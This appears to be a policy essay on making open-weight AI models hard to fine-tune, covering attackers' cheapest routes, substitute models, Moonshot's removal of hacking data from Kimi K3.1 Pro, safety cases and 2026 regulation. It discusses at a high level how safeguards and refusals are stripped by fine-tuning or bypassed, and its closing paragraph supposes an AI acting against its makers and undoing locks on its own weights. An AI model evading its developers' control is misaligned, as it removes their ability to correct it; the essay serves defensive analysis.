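Being hard to extend is a modest safety asset. It helps most against accidents. Against deliberate misuse, it helps only while attackers have no easier way to get the same ability, and another comparable open-weight model often appears within months.

### The cheapest route

Someone who wants a model for a harmful task doesn't have to defeat any particular limit. They can remove the limit, adapt a different open-weight model, train a model on a stronger one's outputs, or train one from scratch. For a given level of ability,

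attacker's cost = the lowest of (removing the limit, adapting a substitute, copying, training from scratch)

A limit protects people only as far as it raises this lowest cost. The cost ratio used earlier compares removal only with training from scratch, so a limit can score well on it while attackers use another model. The table uses invented numbers to show how much this can matter.

| Route | No limit | Limit, with an unrestricted substitute | Limit, no substitute |
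|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the ability from this model | $50 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Adapting a substitute | $500 | $500 | Not available |
| Copying a stronger model's outputs | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Training from scratch | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cheapest route | $50 | $500 | $20,000 |

In both cases with a limit, the developer could truthfully report that the defence makes attacking the model 400 times as expensive. But if there is a substitute, the attacker pays only ten times as much as before. Suppose the developer then strengthens the defence so that removing it costs $200,000. This raises the attacker's cost only if there is no substitute, and then only to $100,000, because copying becomes the cheapest route.

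A higher cost also means fewer people can attack. Suppose 1,000 people want this ability: 600 can spend up to $100, 300 up to $1,000, 90 up to $50,000, and ten can spend millions. If an attack costs $500, 400 of them can afford it. If it costs $20,000, 100 can.

A limit that stops many of 1,000 attackers may still not protect anyone, because a single attacker who succeeds can post the result for the other 999. If each successful attacker has a 2% chance of posting it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.03% with 400 successful attackers (0.98⁴⁰⁰), 13% with 100 and 82% with ten. A limit therefore has to stop nearly all the capable attackers before it does much to stop the rest.

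### How close are the substitutes?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. A publicly available closed model had first reached that model's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores sooner with models they kept private, so the true gap could be longer.

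Other measures give similar or longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't train on private test questions, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

A closed model that is three months ahead is not an unrestricted substitute, because the company running it can refuse requests and ban users. What matters more for a limit is how far apart the open-weight models are. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo are about three months apart. If Kimi had a strong limit and its rivals did not, the limit might hold attackers back for roughly that long. A limit on Ergo would achieve much less, since anyone could already download the more capable Kimi. (Both estimates assume that ability in the blocked subject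 follows general ability, which it may not.)

In hacking, unrestricted substitutes already exist. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. CAISI found that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was better at developing exploits than GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not hinder this work.

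Moonshot then tried to limit the next version's skill at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company traced the model's growing skill to security material in two later stages of training, one that used general text and one that rewarded the model for completing tasks. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept ordinary programming tasks. It tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, allowing three attempts at each. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security material.

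The share of unsolved tasks therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can make more than three attempts. The removal made Moonshot's release less useful to attackers than it would otherwise have been, although the released model is still better at these tasks than the previous Kimi model, K3. The comparison doesn't show how hard it would be to train the missing skill back in.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot aims not to release open-weight models that are better at hacking than the best models already available. Moonshot argues that K3.1 Pro trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. But those closed models run on their owners' servers, so an attacker who downloads K3.1 Pro can avoid monitoring, even if the model is slightly weaker.

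Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is an ordinary part of AI development. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by other open models, including an earlier Kimi model, in the last phase of training Inkling. An attacker could do the same, though some skills may transfer poorly this way. The Decoder suggests poor transfer as a possible reason why Kimi K3 is so far behind the leading American models at developing exploits.

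### What a limit can buy

A limit that delays attackers helps only if people use the extra time to protect themselves. Suppose a software flaw becomes public and most users install the fix within a week. A two-week delay would prevent most of the harm, but a one-day delay would prevent little. In biology, preparing a defence can take years, so even a three-month delay would make much less difference.

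Accidents are the one case in which substitutes don't matter. A clinic that accidentally weakens its model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on appointment notes won't look for another way to weaken them if that one fails. Any limit that survives the clinic's training therefore prevents the accident, even if an attacker could easily remove it.

A limit might also reduce the damage if someone steals a closed model. The company's filters and monitoring stay on its servers, but a limit in the weights goes with the stolen copy. The limit would also matter more than on most open models, because the best closed models are ahead of every open-weight one and the thief would have no equal substitute. However, the company needs a trainable version for its own work, and a thief who takes that version avoids any lock on the others. Leaving a subject out of every version would avoid this problem. But thieves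 able to break into a leading AI company probably also have the money to train the model further.

Finally, a reliable limit could let a developer release weights it would otherwise keep private. Tse and colleagues note that open weights let users keep sensitive data on their own premises and adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite a count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier.

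Releasing a model with a limit on how far it can be extended is safer than releasing it without one, but may be riskier than not releasing it at all. The second comparison is the relevant one when the developer would not release the model without the limit.

### What a limit can cost

That makes false assurance the most serious objection. If a developer releases a model because nobody has broken its limit yet, and someone breaks it a month later, the limit has made people less safe. Developers can reduce this danger by stating exactly which attacks they tested, as Qi and colleagues recommend. They can remove it by releasing only models that would be acceptable without the limit, but then the limit no longer lets them release models more openly and is useful only as a second layer of protection.

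Time also favours the attacker, because a developer can't strengthen the limit on copies people have already downloaded. If the cost of removing it halves every year, a hypothetical cost of $20,000 falls to $625 after five years. One counterargument is that newer models will have overtaken the old one long before then, so the limit mostly has to work in the first months. This is a good argument about hacking, because people can fix the flaws an old model can exploit. It is weaker for biology, because instructions for making a dangerous pathogen may work just as well in five years.

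Making models hard to extend also affects legitimate users. Thinking Machines notes that the winners of a US government competition in AI cybersecurity had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss into classifiers that help detect harmful content. Researchers also discovered how shallow refusals are by examining and changing open weights. Blocking all fine-tuning would have prevented the first two projects and hindered the research on refusals. Filtering does less damage, but Casper and colleagues note that attacking and defending computer systems require closely related knowledge, so a model that lacks one kind may be worse at the other task.

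A company can offer approved defenders an unlocked version of the model on its own servers, where it can monitor their fine-tuning and withdraw access. Thinking Machines sells a service of this kind. This works for organisations that can pass the approval checks and send their data to someone else, but not for a hospital that chose an open-weight model because its records must stay on site.

A model that resists harmful training may also resist repair. Suppose a hospital discovers that its model recommends the wrong dose of a drug. If the model is an ordinary open-weight one, the hospital can fix the error by fine-tuning it. If SpecDef has locked the model, the hospital must wait for the developer, who can correct an unlocked copy and then lock the corrected version in seconds. That works as long as the developer still maintains the model. Tse and colleagues add that a flaw in a popular model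 spreads to every product built on it, and that a correction reaches only those who install it.

The last objection is that a secret such as Wang and colleagues' mask lets the developer decide who may adapt a model that everyone else can only use as it is. The developer could sell that permission, deny it to competitors, or grant it only to customers a government approves of. This would undercut two of the benefits that Tse and colleagues claim for open weights, which are greater competition and spreading control of AI beyond a few companies.

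Other proposals would give the developer even more control. Casper and colleagues discuss tying a model to approved hardware, or releasing it in encrypted form so that users need the developer to encrypt each input. They don't count either as an open-weight release in the usual sense, and the encrypted form is so far practical only for models with tens of millions of weights.

Several institutions could share a key so that no single one controls access, though each extra holder could also leak it. Filtering has no key, so it avoids this problem. The developer still chooses what to leave out but has no special power over the copies afterwards. Anyone with the missing material can try to teach it to the model.

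### What would a safety case need?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* why the approach used in aviation and nuclear power fits AI badly. Engineers in those industries certify a design that then stays mostly the same, whereas fine-tuning and new software can change an AI system's risks after its approval. Open-weight models are an extreme example, because many modified versions can follow the one the developer tested.

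Developers can argue that a model is unable to do the harmful task, or that it adds little to the risk from what already exists. OpenAI made the first argument when it released gpt-oss, showing that the model stayed below the company's danger threshold even after OpenAI modified it in its own attack. But much of that inability came from the model's general weaknesses, not from a limit that OpenAI had designed. Thinking Machines relied mainly on the second argument when it released Inkling, comparing it with existing open-weight models. It accepted that matching them was not enough, and also considered whether Inkling was easier to customise or use in harmful ways.

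A safety case that rests on a designed limit would need a narrow main claim, such as "For six months after release, no team with $50,000 can make this model more helpful for task X than the tools they already have." The developer would need at least the following evidence.

- Scores on the chosen test track real ability at the task. WMDP-Bio alone wouldn't be enough.
- The strongest attacks within that budget fail, including attacks that combine further training with documents, tools and extra computing time.
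- There is a reason to expect attacks that nobody has tried to fail as well.
- The tools that attackers already have are weaker, and someone will repeat the comparison when new models appear.

Repeated testing can't replace a reason to expect untried attacks to fail. If 300 randomly chosen attacks all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such attacks succeed. But if the true success rate were 1%, an attacker who tried another 300 would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The calculation also covers only the kinds of attack the tester sampled from, and a skilled attacker will look for a different kind.

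Filtering offers the best reason of this sort, because a model can't easily recover facts that were never in its training data. Training against simulated attacks gives little reason to expect resistance to very different ones, and a numerical lock such as SpecDef can be bypassed by a known method. Even filtering couldn't support the example claim if attackers can find the relevant papers. When O'Brien and colleagues let an attacker both fine-tune a model and give it the relevant text, none of their defences held. An inability argument based on filtering is therefore most convincing for knowledge that attackers can't easily get elsewhere.

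### What do the 2026 frameworks do with these methods?

Tse and colleagues' framework, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, sorts models into three zones. Developers may release green models fully, should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should suspend the release of red ones. A model is green only if its risk is broadly acceptable both as released and after likely modifications, including malicious fine-tuning. A capability limit that survives such modifications could therefore help a model qualify as green, but the framework doesn't specify how much tamper resistance is enough.

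The framework describes filtering as among the most durable defences available, and tamper-resistant training as promising but hard to make reliable. Filters that run alongside a model are easy to switch off, but Tse and colleagues still recommend them against accidents and unsophisticated users. They also want developers to set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, and to report wider uncertainty in their estimates of the remaining risk, because limits may fail after release.

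They also apply a version of the substitute argument, under which models that exceed the best closed ones should get the most intensive testing and those well below need only lighter checks. This makes sense for judging the harm that one release adds, but models should be ranked by their ability in the dangerous subject as well as their general ability. A model far behind overall could still be the best one available for a particular harmful task.

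Thinking Machines gives these methods a smaller part in its July 2026 framework. The company relies on testing and on widening access in stages, so that defenders can use a model before attackers can change it. A strong limit on extending the model's capabilities could shorten those stages, but the company doesn't say how strong it would have to be.

### Does any law require tamper resistance?

No law covered here requires a developer to build a model that is hard to extend. The closest is the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, these rules become enforceable in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones.

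Companies can comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires them to decide before release whether a model's risks are acceptable. If not, they must add safeguards and assess the model again. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attacks, including fine-tuning attacks, well enough for the way the company plans to distribute the model. The chapter therefore gives credit for tamper resistance in general terms, but it doesn't specify a method or set a minimum number of training steps or a minimum cost for a successful attack.

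The law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists training a model to refuse harmful requests and widening access in phases among the code's examples of safeguards. Refusal training alone would probably not meet the standard for an open-weight model, because outsiders can remove it so easily. The code also says that better methods should reduce a danger without unnecessarily harming useful abilities, for example in biology, which favours a narrow filter over a lock on all further training.

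Many open-weight developers fall outside these rules. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. Someone who changes a model substantially can become its provider under EU law and take on duties of their own, but that is unlikely to deter anyone who already intends to break the law.

Özcan and colleagues surveyed policy in the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom in July 2025. They described no rule outside the EU that required tamper resistance. The United States had no enforceable framework for open-weight models, and China's rules for generative AI focused on issues like content and users' rights.

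In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne. The proposal was still open for comment later that month. Such rules could give developers a reason to leave hacking ability out of a model, but developers would have little reason to make that ability hard to add back unless regulators also tested modified copies.

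### Which dangers does it reduce?

The safety case for making a model hard to extend is strongest for accidental misuse, where the limit only has to survive ordinary training. Selective methods suit this purpose better than a lock on all fine-tuning, which prevents accidents but also stops everyone from adapting the model. Even here the evidence is mixed, because defences that helped one model against lightly contaminated data often did much less for another.

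Low-skill attackers can't remove a strong limit, but they can download a copy of the model from someone who has removed it, and thousands of models without refusals are already available. For these attackers, a limit works only if it also stops almost everyone more skilled, or if hosting platforms remove modified copies quickly. The size of the largest models gives some protection too. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Most people would have to rent machines or use a copy that somebody else runs, and either could leave a trace.

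Current limits add little protection against well-funded attackers, who can pay for many training runs, hire specialists and choose the cheapest route. A numerical lock is unlikely to delay them, but filtering may if the knowledge it removes is scarce and no other model has it.

Making a system hard to extend may even do more harm than good for loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and they can't stop it. Such a system could gain ability by using tools or building a successor, and a lock on its own weights would prevent neither. A lock that its makers could not undo would also stop them from using further training, one of the main ways to correct a model that behaves badly. A capable enough system with access to its own weights might be able to undo any lock that its makers could.
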